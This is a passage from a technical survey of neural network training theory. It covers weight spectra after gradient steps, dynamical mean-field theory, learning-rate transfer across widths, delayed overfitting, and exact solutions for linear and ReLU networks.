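An outlier reveals a learned direction in the linear models, and in a nonlinear network it can also change which functions the network can learn. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, study the smallest departure from a random feature model. They start with a random two-layer network, take one gradient step on the hidden weights, and then fit the last layer by ridge regression on fresh examples. The input dimension, the number of neurons and the number of examples grow in proportion.

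Let aᵢ be the initial last-layer weight of neuron i. The network's initial output is negligible in their scaling, so the step moves that neuron's weight vector by an amount proportional to

aᵢ · (1/m) Σⱼ yⱼ f′(wᵢ·xⱼ) xⱼ.

Replacing the slope f′ by its average, √ζ, turns this into √ζ aᵢb, with

b = (1/m) Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ.

The first gradient update is almost exactly a rank-one matrix that moves every neuron along the same vector b, by different distances. Ba and colleagues proved that the error in this approximation is smaller than the gradient by a factor of about √m, ignoring logarithms. As the learning rate increases, the hidden weights therefore go through a BBP transition, while the bulk of their spectrum stays the same.

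The vector b is a noisy estimate of the linear part of the target. Suppose the target is u·x, the network uses shifted ReLU and has as many neurons as input dimensions, and there are four examples per input dimension. Then the squared length of b is about 1 + 1/4, and an outlier appears when the learning rate s exceeds about 1.8 in Ba and colleagues' units. The squared overlap between the outlier's singular vector and u cannot exceed 1/1.25 = 0.8 at any learning rate, because four examples per input dimension determine the direction of u only that accurately.

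The effect of the step depends on how s scales with the size of the network. If s stays fixed, the update's largest singular value is comparable to that of W₀, but each weight changes by a vanishing fraction. The neurons' weight vectors remain nearly perpendicular, and the linear-plus-noise equivalent still holds. Ba and colleagues proved this equivalence for odd activation functions and any fixed number of steps. They also proved that the first step lowers the test error relative to random features if the target and the activation function both have a linear part. But the network still learns only the linear part of the target, though more accurately than frozen features can, so it cannot beat the best linear model.

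If s grows as √n₁, the update changes each weight by an amount comparable to its initial size, and the equivalence fails. This helps with certain targets that depend on a single direction. For these, Ba and colleagues proved that ridge regression on the new features has a lower error than the best linear model, and therefore than the NTK and a wide range of other fixed kernels.

### Larger steps add one polynomial at a time

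Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, filled in the range between these two cases by letting s grow as m^α, with α between 0 and 1/2. They looked at the matrix of hidden outputs instead of the weights. The step shifts the weighted sum of neuron i on example x by

δ = s√ζ aᵢ(b·x).

Expanding the activation function in powers of δ gives a series of rank-one matrices. The kth matrix is the outer product of two vectors, one with entries (b·x)ᵏ for each example and the other with entries aᵢᵏ for each neuron.

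Each aᵢ is of order 1/√m, so the kth of these matrices has a singular value of order m^(kα + 1 − k/2). The singular values in the bulk are of order √m, so the kth matrix produces an outlier if α > (k − 1)/(2k), provided that the activation function has a component of degree k. There is one outlier for α below 1/4, two between 1/4 and 1/3, and three between 1/3 and 3/8, and the number keeps growing as α approaches 1/2.

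Moniri and colleagues proved that these outliers determine how much training and test error improve. With the first outlier, the last layer can fit the linear part of the target better. With the second, the network also begins to learn the quadratic part, which acts as noise at this number of examples if the features are frozen. The errors stay constant within each range of α and jump at its ends.

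To test this, they compared the target u·x plus noise of variance 1 with the target u·x + ((u·x)² − 1)/√2, whose quadratic term also has variance 1. In a random feature model, Mei and Montanari had found almost the same errors for pairs of targets like this. After one gradient step in a network with 300 inputs, 500 neurons and 1,000 examples, the two errors agreed up to about α = 1/4, beyond which the quadratic target had the lower error. At this size, α = 1/4 and α = 1/3 correspond to learning rates of only 5.6 and 10, so one should not expect sharp jumps. Moniri and colleagues also note that convergence to the theory can be slow.

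All the new features are powers of the same quantity b·x, so one step can help with x₁ + (x₁² − 1)/√2 but not with the quadratic part of x₁ + (x₂² − 1)/√2. If the target has no linear part, b contains only sampling noise, and the outliers still appear but do not reduce the error.

### When the outliers merge with the bulk

At α = 1/2, the number of predicted outliers becomes infinite and the expansion breaks down. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2024) solved this case for targets that depend on one direction u in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features*. They took the gradient step on a much larger set of examples, whose size grows slightly faster than the number of inputs, so that b points almost exactly along u.

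After the step, neuron i computes f(z + cᵢt), where t = u·x, z is the neuron's original weighted sum, and cᵢ is proportional to aᵢ. For a fixed t, this is an ordinary random neuron with a shifted activation function, so a linear-plus-noise equivalent applies. But its slope and noise level depend on t, which varies between examples, so a single pair of numbers like η and ζ no longer describes the layer. Dandi and colleagues derived self-consistent equations that average over t, and used them to obtain the spectrum of the Gram matrix and the exact test error.

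In the plotted case, a ReLU layer with 0.8 examples per input, the bulk is wider than at initialization and has a longer upper tail. A few very large eigenvalues, which grow in proportion to the input dimension, lie far outside the bulk. Looking only for outliers at this step size would therefore miss part of the effect of training. Trained networks also often have longer tails, and this calculation shows that a single large step can produce them.

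The network can now learn nonlinear functions of t from a number of examples proportional to the input dimension, but the initial last-layer weights determine which ones. Averaging f(z + cᵢt) over z gives the function of t that neurons with the same cᵢ have in common. If f is the error function and all the aᵢ are equal, the result is a single S-shaped curve, so the network can express only monotonic functions of t. With two different values of aᵢ, it can combine two such curves into a function that rises and falls. In simulations with 2,048 ReLU neurons and a tanh target, using two or four values of aᵢ instead of one lowered the test error substantially, in agreement with the theory.

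The proof assumes that the last-layer weights take finitely many values, that the target has a linear part, and that the activation function is odd. The last assumption excludes the ReLU layers in these figures, although the predictions fit them well.

### What a second step adds

Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, asked whether a second gradient step can overcome the two restrictions of the first. Let the learning rates of the two steps grow as n₁^α₁ and n₁^α₂, with both exponents below 1/2. By the second step, the slope f′ of each neuron depends on b·x, so the gradient is no longer rank one. It contains a series of directions

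b₂,ₖ = (1/m) Σⱼ yⱼ(b·xⱼ)ᵏ xⱼ.

The kth direction adds a matrix of size n₁^(α₂ − k(1/2 − α₁)) to the weights. The number of new directions large enough to matter is therefore α₂/(1/2 − α₁), rounded down. If α₁ + α₂ is less than 1/2, there are none, and two steps on the same examples are equivalent to one step with the combined learning rate.

Whether the new directions tell us anything about the target depends on whether the second step uses the same examples as the first. Suppose the target is He₃(u·x), which has no linear part. After one step, b is pure sampling noise. But b is a sum over the training examples, so its inner product with one of those examples is

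b·xⱼ ≈ (n₀/m) yⱼ + noise.

The first term comes from the example's own contribution to b. If the second step reuses the examples, b₂,₂ contains the average of yⱼ³xⱼ, which points partly along u because the cube of a cubic Hermite polynomial has a linear part. With fresh examples the first term is missing, and Moniri and Hassani proved that the second step then never aligns with a direction along which the target has no linear part.

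They simulated this target with a tanh network of 20,000 neurons, 14,000 inputs and 40,000 examples, using α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.4. The formula gives two new directions, but the coefficient of the first vanishes because tanh is odd. As predicted, the weight matrix had one outlier after the first step and two after the second. The top singular vector was b, which is unrelated to the target. The second singular vector overlapped u when the examples were reused, but not when they were fresh.

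With frozen features, learning this target would take on the order of n₀³ examples. Here the weights align with its direction using fewer than three examples per input dimension. Moniri and Hassani proved the alignment for polynomial activation functions but did not calculate the resulting test error. For a target that is a sum of functions of several perpendicular directions, their formulas also allow the second step to learn more than one of those directions, which a single rank-one update cannot do.

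## Following the spectrum through a whole training run

Each weight update depends on the data and on the initial weights, so theorems that assume independent matrices do not apply to a trained network. In 2019, Benigni and Péché acknowledged that this limits their own multilayer theorem, writing that the correlation caused by weight updates "does not seem to be tractable yet".

The square random matrix W₀ from the previous section, with σ = r = 1, illustrates how much this dependence matters. An independent rank-one signal added to W₀ produces an outlier once its strength exceeds 1. Suppose training instead multiplies the output of W₀ along one unit vector g by 1 + c. The update is c g(gᵀW₀), a rank-one matrix of strength |c|, and it produces an outlier once c exceeds √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41. At c = 1, the outlier is at 5.33. At c = −2, the update only reverses the sign of the output along g, so it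 leaves every singular value unchanged, whereas an independent signal of the same strength, 2, would produce an outlier at 6.25.

To predict the spectrum, we therefore need to know how the updates relate to W₀ as well as how large they are. Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) tracks both.

### From many variables to one

DMFT is easiest to follow in a linear system without any training. Let N variables obey

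dh/dt = −Mh + j(t),

where M is a symmetric random matrix whose entries have variance 1/N, and j is a small external push. Bordelon and Pehlevan describe this system by two averages:

C(t, t′) = (1/N) Σ hᵢ(t)hᵢ(t′) and R(t, t′) = (1/N) Σ ∂hᵢ(t)/∂jᵢ(t′).

The correlation function C measures how similar the system's states are at two times. The response function R measures how much a small push to a variable at time t′ still affects that variable at time t.

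Now add one more variable, h₀, with its own random connections to the others. It receives N small, independent influences, which add up to Gaussian noise u(t) with covariance C. It also disturbs the other variables slightly, and those disturbances come back to it. Each echo is only of order 1/N, but there are N of them, and their sum is almost the same on every random draw. The new variable therefore obeys

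dh₀/dt = u(t) + ∫ R(t, t′)h₀(t′) dt′ + j₀(t),

where the integral runs over all earlier times. Nothing distinguishes the new variable from the old ones, so they all obey this equation. Averaging its solutions over the noise must give back the same C and R, which is the condition that determines them.

In this system, R depends only on the time lag τ = t − t′ and equals the average of exp(−λτ) over the spectrum of M. As in the first section, a Laplace transform turns R into the Stieltjes transform G, up to a sign convention that doesn't matter for a symmetric spectrum. The equation for h₀ becomes zG = 1 + G², which gives the semicircle density √(4 − λ²)/(2π). So DMFT recovers the known spectrum of a fixed matrix. Its advantage is that the same argument still works when the matrix changes over time, where R depends on both times separately and can't be reduced to a single spectrum.

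### Networks that reuse their starting weights

In 2022, Bordelon and Pehlevan derived equations of this kind for wide networks that learn features. Lauditi and colleagues summarise the theory and build on it. Consider a hidden layer in a network with N neurons per layer. Let p(s) be the features that enter the layer at step s, and let g(s) be the error signal that returns to it, scaled to include the learning rate and the residual. After t steps, the weights are

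W(t) = W(0) + (1/N) Σ g(s)p(s)ᵀ,

where the sum runs over the steps before t and the entries of W(0) have variance σ²/N. (With batches of B examples, each step contributes B such terms.) The layer's weighted sums are then

h(t) = W(0)p(t) + Σ C(t, s)g(s), with C(t, s) = p(t)·p(s)/N.

In the second term, an old update affects the present output in proportion to how much the present features resemble those at the time of the update.

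The first term looks like a random matrix applied to an unrelated vector, but p(t) depends on W(0). Earlier error signals travelled backwards through W(0) and changed the weights that now produce p(t). DMFT separates out this dependence:

W(0)p(t) = u(t) + σ² Σ R(t, s)g(s).

Here u is Gaussian noise with covariance σ²C, and R(t, s) is the average sensitivity of p(t) to the earlier backward signal W(0)ᵀg(s). The R term is an echo like the one in the linear system. A similar pair of equations describes the backward signals.

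As the width goes to infinity, C and R stop varying between random starts, and the neurons in a layer behave like independent copies of one random process. For a nonlinear activation function, the averages that give C and R usually have no formula, but one can estimate them by simulating many copies of the process and averaging over them.

### Locating outliers in trained weights

Once C and R are known, Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon apply DMFT a second time to find the spectrum. They introduce an artificial probe vector ψ that evolves as dψ/dτ = Mψ, where M = W(t)ᵀW(t) is fixed at one training time t. The probe's average response gives the bulk, which is still exactly the Marchenko–Pastur law because a fixed number of rank-one updates cannot change an average over infinitely many eigenvalues. The probe's overlaps with the vectors p(s) and g(s) give the outliers, because these overlaps become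 infinite when z equals an outlier.

This gives the condition

det A(z) = 0.

For S rank-one updates, A(z) is a 4S × 4S matrix built from the Stieltjes transform of the bulk and the correlation and response functions of the forward and backward signals. With a single update and zero response functions, the condition reduces to the one in the previous section for an independent signal. In the example with the factor 1 + c, the response function is nonzero, and the condition gives the correct threshold of 0.41.

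Lauditi and colleagues first tested the method on a system that generates its own signal. A vector v evolves as dv/dt = −Mv while a learning rule keeps adding a small multiple of vvᵀ to M. The random part of M turns v towards the eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalues, so the added matrix depends strongly on that random part. After 200 time steps, the predicted outliers matched the measured ones.

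They then trained a tanh network with three hidden layers on the target z + z²/2, where z is a linear function of ten inputs. The theory closely predicted how the correlations between features changed, when the largest eigenvalue of the hidden weights left the bulk, and how far it went. With small random batches, the largest eigenvalue followed an irregular path, and the theory tracked that too.

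The image-recognition test was less demanding because it did not compare the outliers with calculated positions. It used convolutional networks with residual connections, trained on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 steps with plain SGD and batches of 128 images. At widths up to 2,048 channels, the bulk stayed in place while a few singular values moved out of it along nearly the same paths at every width. Even networks with 256 channels behaved much like the widest ones. Calculating the outliers' positions for such a task would take too much computation. A direct count gives 128,000 rank-one updates, so A(z) would have 512,000 rows, and the computation needed to find the outliers grows as the cube of the number of updates.

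The number of updates also exceeds the number of rows in any of the weight matrices, so the assumption of a small, fixed number of updates does not literally hold. The spectrum still had a bulk plus outliers because most updates pointed in a few shared directions. This is a finding about CIFAR-10 and does not follow from the theorem.

### What "exact" means here

These theories are exact in the sense that they give a closed set of equations whose solution becomes correct as the network grows. They seldom give a formula for the loss or the weights at time t, so researchers usually solve the equations numerically. The derivations rely on methods from physics that are not fully rigorous, although mathematicians have proved some DMFT equations.

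It matters just as much which quantities stay fixed as the width grows. In the theory for nonlinear networks, the width goes to infinity while the input dimension, batch size, number of steps and depth stay fixed. Any two sufficiently wide networks then have the same loss curve, so the theory cannot explain why wider models usually perform better.

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, instead let the width, input dimension and number of examples grow in proportion. In this limit, the loss depends on the width, and their theory reproduces the advantage of wider networks throughout training. However, the theory covers only deep linear networks, which have no activation functions. Their signals stay linear in the random fields that drive them, so the equations close in terms of C and R even though the weights still multiply one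 another.

| | Very wide networks | Proportional limit |
|---|---|---|
| What grows | Width | Width, input dimension, and number of examples or batch size |
| What stays fixed | Input dimension, batch size, steps, depth | Ratios of the growing quantities, number of outputs, steps, depth |
| Activation functions | Nonlinear | None |
| Data in the solved cases | A fixed stream of examples | Independent Gaussian inputs with a linear target |
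| Loss depends on width | No | Yes |

In the proportional theory, reusing data also has different effects from drawing new examples. When every step uses the same dataset, the residuals include a contribution from earlier steps, because the weights have already adapted to those examples. Fresh batches remove this contribution but add sampling noise at each step, and smaller batches add more noise.

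Lauditi and colleagues showed that their determinant condition applies in this limit as well. In a deep linear network with a fixed number of outputs C, the Marchenko–Pastur bulk stays in place and C outliers grow out of it. (Several closed-form solutions also exist for deep linear networks, but they start from special weights, which the next section covers.)

### Why a learning rate can carry over to a wider network

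Searching for a good learning rate in a very large model takes a lot of compute, so engineers prefer to find one in a small model and reuse it. Whether this works depends on the parameterization, meaning how the output and the learning rate scale with width. The first section compared the maximal update parameterization (μP), which divides the last layer's weighted sum by the width N, with the NTK parameterization, which divides it by √N.

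We can see the difference by putting together N copies of the two-weight network from the first section. The output is

(1/(γN)) Σ aᵢbᵢ,

and we multiply the gradient by γ²N, as Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon do. In μP, γ is the same at every width, while in the NTK parameterization it shrinks as 1/√N. Suppose the weights start with mean square 1 and an output of zero. The NTK, with this scaling, is the average of aᵢ² + bᵢ² and starts at 2. Under gradient flow, the square of the NTK minus 4γ² times the square of the output never changes, so fitting a target y takes the NTK to

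2√(1 + γ²y²).

Near the solution, gradient descent is stable for learning rates below 2 divided by this number. The results below are for y = 3, with γ = 1 at width 64 in both parameterizations.

| Width | Final NTK, μP | Largest stable rate, μP | Final NTK, NTK parameterization | Largest stable rate, NTK parameterization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.32 | 0.32 | 6.32 | 0.32 |
| 256 | 6.32 | 0.32 | 3.61 | 0.55 |
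| 1,024 | 6.32 | 0.32 | 2.50 | 0.80 |

In μP, the same learning rate works at all three widths. In the NTK parameterization, fitting the target takes smaller weight changes in a wider network, so its NTK grows less and training stays stable at higher learning rates. A rate of 0.7 would work at width 1,024 but make the narrower networks unstable.

In a linear network with many inputs, the growth occurs in particular directions and appears as outliers in the spectrum. For one hidden layer and unlimited data, each NTK eigenvalue is an eigenvalue of the first layer's suitably normalised WᵀW plus the mean squared last-layer weight. The largest outlier of WᵀW therefore determines the largest NTK eigenvalue, which limits the learning rate.

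Lauditi and colleagues calculated this eigenvalue for deep linear networks in the proportional limit. In μP, it followed nearly the same path at every width after the outlier emerged, and the largest stable learning rate varied only slightly with width. In the NTK parameterization, width strongly affected when the outlier emerged and how it grew afterward. Higher learning rates made the eigenvalue rise faster until it reached the edge of stability.

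For linear networks on random data, the theory thus explains how the loss can improve with width while the largest stable learning rate stays almost constant. However, the best learning rate need not be the largest stable one. Extending the explanation to language models requires more care, because their weight spectra do not look like a fixed bulk with a few outliers.

### When training reshapes the bulk

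Lauditi and colleagues found the first clear departure in a ResNet18, a standard image classifier with residual connections, which they trained on ImageNet with a width of 256. The test loss dropped after the network had seen about 100,000 images. Over the same period, the whole spectrum of a hidden layer changed shape. The bulk moved left, and a continuous tail grew beyond the Marchenko–Pastur edge.

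The effect was stronger in small GPT-style language models with six layers and widths from 192 to 1,536, trained on 4 billion tokens of web text. At every width, the trained spectra did not consist of an unchanged bulk plus a limited number of outliers, so the determinant condition did not apply.

Their proposed explanation is the number of outputs. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, but ImageNet has 1,000, and the language models have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Each output can contribute its own error signal. If the number of outputs is comparable to the width, even a single gradient step can change the weights in a number of directions that grows with the network. Such an update affects a finite fraction of the eigenvalues.

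They calculated this effect for a linear network with one hidden layer after one gradient step. Let χ be the number of outputs per input dimension, and let γ measure the size of the update. With unlimited data and a width much larger than the input dimension, all eigenvalues of the normalised first-layer matrix WᵀW start at 1. The step adds a random matrix of high rank, and the upper edge of the bulk moves to

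1 + γ²(1 + 1/√χ)².

For γ = χ = 1, the eigenvalues all start at 1 and spread across the whole interval from 1 to 5 without any outlier emerging.

The upper edge can still be consistent across widths. At large but finite width, its relative correction is about

(1/ν)[√χ + χ/(γ²(1 + √χ))],

where ν is the width divided by the input dimension. For γ = χ = 1, this is 1.5/ν, so the edge is within about 10% of its limit once the network is 15 times as wide as its input. Learning rates could therefore still transfer between wide models with many outputs, although the reason would be a stable edge instead of a stable outlier.

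The calculation shows that having many outputs is enough to reshape the bulk, but the experiments do not establish that this was the cause, because the networks also differed in how they were trained. The CIFAR-10 networks used plain SGD, while the ImageNet and language models used Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient separately and so may not preserve the gradient matrix's low rank. The language models also used weight decay, which shrinks the initial random weights. A more direct test would train the same model with the same optimizer on different numbers of classes.

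It is also unclear why the bulk shifts left. In the very wide limit, the single step can only raise eigenvalues, so it explains the upper tail better than the leftward shift. If the measured matrix was rescaled to a standard variance, the growing tail could have pushed the rest of the spectrum down, but weight decay or later training steps might also contribute in other models. The theory does not yet cover those later steps, because the layers become correlated after the first one.

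### Feature learning first, overfitting later

*Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) studies how a nonlinear network overfits a dataset whose size grows with the network, which neither limit in the earlier table describes. As an additional approximation, it treats the residual on each example as a random function of the weights and replaces it with a Gaussian one that has the same mean and covariance. The resulting DMFT is exact for the Gaussian model and approximate for the original network.

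The network's output is (1/N) Σ aᵢf(wᵢ·x), and gradient flow trains both layers while keeping each wᵢ at length 1. The target is a function of the single projection u·x, plus noise. The numbers of inputs and examples go to infinity first, then the width N does, with the number of examples per first-layer weight held fixed. If the last-layer weights aᵢ start at a size that doesn't depend on N, training passes through three periods.

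| Training time | Training error | Test error | Size of the aᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Falls | Falls with it | Order 1 |
| Between 1 and N | Falls slowly | Roughly constant | Growing, but far below √N |
| Order N and later | Falls to zero | Rises | Order √N |

The network learns the direction u in the first period. It does not fit much of the noise until the third, when its test error rises towards that of a kernel method whose kernel does not depend on the data. Montanari and Urbani call this feature unlearning. The test error behaves like the temporary outliers in the previous section, but Montanari and Urbani's calculation does not follow the spectrum of the weights.

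The delay comes from the time the last-layer weights aᵢ take to grow. A classical bound by Bartlett limits the noise such a network can fit to a constant times the average size of the aᵢ divided by √N. The aᵢ must therefore grow to order √N before the network can fit noise of a fixed size. When the labels are pure noise, DMFT predicts that the aᵢ grow roughly as t/√N after an initial period, so this takes a time of order N.

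The size of the aᵢ changes much more slowly than everything else in the network, so at each moment the training error is close to the value it would eventually reach if the aᵢ stayed frozen at their current size. The size of the aᵢ therefore controls how much noise the network can fit. In numerical solutions, the current training error and this eventual value seem to coincide for large N, but whether they are exactly equal is an open problem.

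If the aᵢ instead begin at order √N, the network first behaves lazily and learns the best linear approximation to the target in a time of order 1/N. By a time of order 1, the hidden weights have moved a long way and the training error has fallen further, but the test error has not improved. The hidden weights moved perpendicular to u, so the network fitted noise and the nonlinear part of the target without learning the relevant feature. Large changes in the hidden weights therefore do not by themselves show that a network has learned something useful.

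Montanari and Urbani compared these predictions with ordinary two-layer networks trained by SGD. For a target with 200 inputs and 0.3 examples per first-layer weight, the measured errors and last-layer weights matched the theory well, even though the theory uses a Gaussian approximation. In the pure-noise experiments, the curves for different widths lay close together, as predicted, when the size of the aᵢ divided by √N was plotted against t/N. They also proved a lower bound on the time needed to overfit, without relying on the numerical solution.

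Urbani's research institute, IPhT, describes the result in *A scenario for learning in overparametrized neural networks* (2025) as a robust mechanism that explains why huge networks work. That claim goes further than the evidence, which comes from a two-layer model with Gaussian inputs. The scaling also compares networks with the same number of examples per weight, so a network four times as wide has four times as many examples. The fourfold delay in overfitting applies to that comparison, and we should not expect the same delay from widening a network on a fixed dataset.

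## Solving the training equations exactly, from linear networks to ReLU

DMFT usually requires numerical solutions, but for a linear network that starts from suitable weights, we can write a formula for the weights at every time t. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) derives this formula for a network with one hidden layer. Much of the later work on ReLU networks is an attempt to find a similar formula.

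### One equation per mode

The network's output is W₂W₁x, and it trains by gradient flow on half the mean squared error. Suppose the inputs are whitened, so that their Gram matrix M is the identity. The only other property of the data that affects training is the matrix C, the average of yxᵀ over the examples, which records how each target correlates with each input. The training equations are

dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁) and dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ.

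These are cubic in the weights, and in general every weight affects every other. The singular value decomposition of C splits the task into modes. Each mode has an input direction, an output direction and a singular value s, which measures how strongly the two correlate. (In this section, s is this strength and not the learning rate.)

Now suppose the initial weights are aligned with the task. The first layer sends each mode's input direction to a hidden direction of its own, with strength a, and the second layer sends that hidden direction to the mode's output direction, with strength b. The modes then never mix, and each one behaves like the network with two weights in the first section:

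da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab).

The difference a² − b² never changes, so strengths that start equal stay equal. The product p = ab, which is the strength of the mode in the network's output, then obeys

dp/dt = 2p(s − p).

Separating the variables gives the time at which the mode reaches strength p from an initial strength p₀:

t = (1/2s) ln[p(s − p₀) / (p₀(s − p))].

From p₀ = 0.01, a mode with s = 3 is half learned at t = 0.95, and a mode with s = 1 at t = 2.30. In ordinary regression on whitened inputs, both would learn at the same rate, because all the eigenvalues of M equal 1. Here the speed also depends on the targets. The NTK eigenvalue that governs a mode is a² + b² = 2p, so learning speeds up as p grows, and this happens sooner for modes with larger s.

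Smaller initial weights move the modes' learning times further apart. When the stronger mode reaches 90% of its final strength, the weaker one has reached 12% of its own if p₀ = 0.01, but only 0.03% if p₀ = 0.000001. The loss therefore falls in steps with long plateaus between them. On each plateau the weights are near a saddle point, where the network has learned some modes and the others are still close to zero. Saxe and colleagues point out that the loss has no local minima other than global ones, so a plateau always ends. If the hidden layer has fewer neurons than there are modes, the network learns only the strongest modes.

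For L weight matrices of equal strength, the equation becomes

dp/dt = L p^(2 − 2/L) (s − p).

With L = 1, this is the exponential law of regression. Adding layers lengthens the plateaus when the initial strength is small. From p₀ = 0.000001, a mode with s = 1 is half learned at t = 6.9 for L = 2 and at about t = 99 for L = 3. Saxe and colleagues also showed that, for a special class of initial weights whose product doesn't shrink with depth, even an extremely deep network takes only a limited number of extra steps. That calculation includes the smaller learning rate a deep network needs, which falls as 1/L.

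### Which assumptions matter

The formula assumes squared loss, small learning steps, whitened inputs, weights aligned with the task, and layers of equal strength. Random initial weights don't meet the last two conditions, but the formula often works well anyway if the weights are small. Saxe and colleagues tested it on 32 orthogonal inputs, each with 1,000 target features generated from a tree-like hierarchy. They found that the predicted curves were a reasonable approximation for both linear and tanh networks, but warned that the match for tanh probably depends on the problem.

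Dropping the cubic terms, which are negligible at first, shows why small random weights behave this way. The equations become da/dt = sb and db/dt = sa, so a + b grows as exp(st) while a − b shrinks as exp(−st). By the time a strong mode is large enough to affect the loss, its two layers are already aligned. This is called the silent alignment effect, a name that *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) credits to Atanasov and colleagues.

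Later solutions assume less about the initial weights. Braun and colleagues (2022) solved the two-layer equations without requiring the initial weights to align with the task, and Dominé and colleagues (2025) let one layer start stronger than the other by a fixed amount. Both still assume whitened inputs. For an arbitrary input covariance, C and M generally have different singular directions, and the modes interact.

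### What a gate does to the equations

Take a ReLU network with one output and no biases. Neuron i has input weights wᵢ and output weight aᵢ, and its gate gᵢ(x) is 1 when wᵢ·x is positive and 0 otherwise. Gradient flow gives

dwᵢ/dt = aᵢ(cᵢ − Σⱼ aⱼMᵢⱼwⱼ),

where cᵢ is the average of gᵢyx and Mᵢⱼ is the average of gᵢgⱼxxᵀ. In a linear network every gate equals 1, so all the cᵢ are the same vector and all the Mᵢⱼ are the same matrix M. One change of coordinates then simplifies the equations for every neuron.

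With gates, each neuron learns from its own subset of the data, and each pair of neurons interacts through the examples that activate both. Whitening the inputs does not whiten these subsets. For Gaussian inputs and two neurons with perpendicular weights, Mᵢⱼ has eigenvalue 0.41 along the line midway between the two weight vectors, 0.09 along the perpendicular direction in their plane, and 0.25 in every remaining direction. The eigenvectors differ from pair to pair, so no single set of coordinates separates the modes.

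The subsets also change during training. Suppose a neuron with a positive output weight starts at w = (0.1, −0.1), and the data are x₁ = (1, 0) with target 1 and x₂ = (1, 2) with target 0. The neuron is on for x₁ and off for x₂, so at first only x₁ affects it, and its first weight grows. When that weight passes 0.2, the neuron switches on for x₂ too, which adds a new term to the equation. To know when this happens, we need the solution up to that moment. With 1,000 neurons and 1,000 examples there are a million of these on/off states, and solving the equations from one switch to the next would be no simpler than training the network.

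Every partial extension to ReLU avoids this problem by using data for which the gates have no net effect, fixing or averaging the gates, or describing only part of training.

### Symmetric data

In *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024) find a case where the gates cancel exactly. They assume that for every input x with target y, the data also includes −x with target −y. A neuron without a bias is on for only one member of each pair. Both members have the same yx and xxᵀ, so the neuron receives exactly half of the full-data average of each, whichever way its weights point.

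The interactions between neurons also have to simplify, and for this Zhang and colleagues assume that every neuron starts with wᵢ = aᵢr, for a shared unit vector r. They also assume that the positive and the negative output weights have the same total square, A. The network's output is then

A max(0, r·x) − A max(0, −r·x) = A r·x,

which is linear in x, and training preserves this form. The ReLU network computes the same function as a linear network at every moment, except that it learns at half the speed and its weights are √2 times as large. A linear mode that is half learned at t = 0.95 takes until t = 1.90 in the ReLU network. For whitened inputs, Braun and colleagues' solution supplies a formula for the whole trajectory. In simulations from small random weights, which do not satisfy the assumption exactly, the weights were within 0.3% of the prediction.

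This solution covers a ReLU network outside the lazy regime, but that network only ever computes a linear function. ReLU is the sum of z/2 and |z|/2, so a two-layer network without biases is a linear function plus an even one. The only odd functions it can represent are therefore linear. If the target is odd and nonlinear, training ends at the least-squares linear fit. Zhang and colleagues also warn that making a dataset symmetric by adding a mirrored copy of every example, as earlier work did, can prevent a network from learning a task that it might have learned from the original data.

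They found that a ReLU network also resembles several linear networks on two other kinds of data. When all inputs are orthogonal, the neurons split into two groups, which behave like separate linear networks, one trained on the examples with positive labels and the other on those with negative labels. On a version of the XOR problem, in which opposite corners of a square share a label, the ReLU network learned a nonlinear function, but its loss curve closely followed the combined curves of four linear networks, one for each example.

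Deeper ReLU networks can represent nonlinear odd functions, so the proof for symmetric data doesn't extend to them. Zhang and colleagues observed that when the target is linear, the middle layers settle into rank-two matrices with no negative entries. Once the weights have this form, they keep it, and the network follows the equations of a deep linear network with different constants. The claim that training always reaches this form is a conjecture.

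### A linear target from a random start

A finite random sample is almost never symmetric, and random weights are not aligned. *When Both Layers Learn* (Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi, 2026) analyses training without assuming symmetry or alignment. It studies a network with one hidden layer of only two ReLU neurons, where both layers are trained on Gaussian inputs and a linear target w*·x.

Even this small network has infinitely many points where training can get stuck. The correct solution uses one neuron for inputs with w*·x > 0 and the other, with a negative output weight, for the rest. But both neurons can also point along w*, with total strengths c + 1 and −c for any positive c. Their combined output is correct when w*·x is positive. When w*·x is negative, both neurons are off, so the output is zero and neither receives a gradient. Half of the squared error remains. These points are saddles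 with no direction of negative curvature, so the usual arguments that gradient descent escapes saddles do not apply.

Tinaz and colleagues proved that gradient descent from small random weights avoids them. The neurons first turn towards w* and −w*, then grow, and finally approach the exact solution at an exponential rate. The number of examples only has to be proportional to the input dimension, and gradient descent can reuse the same examples at every step.

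The theorem guarantees where training ends and how fast the last phase is, but it doesn't give a formula for the path. It also assumes that the two output weights start with opposite signs. In experiments with random signs, the network got stuck only when both signs were the same, which happens half the time. Wider networks rarely have this problem. In them, the combined weights of all neurons with a positive output weight need to match w*, but no single neuron has to.

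### Gates fixed in advance

To handle nonlinear functions, Jarvis and colleagues use gated deep linear networks, which Saxe and colleagues introduced in 2022. These networks have linear pathways that switch on or off for each example according to a fixed rule. A pathway trains only on the examples for which it is on, and its learning speed depends on the singular values of C for those examples. If each pathway's matrices share singular directions and its weights align with them, the equations again reduce to one small system per mode. Pathways that contribute to the same output are coupled because each is trained on the error the others leave.

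A gated linear network can reproduce any ReLU network by copying the gates of every neuron, but the method is useful only when a few pathways are enough to reproduce the whole network. A small version of XOR is one example. Its four inputs are (±1, ±1, ±Δ), where the first two coordinates form an XOR problem and the sign of the third gives the label directly. A network could use two pathways, one for each label, and separate the classes with a plane, or it could use four pathways, one for each example.

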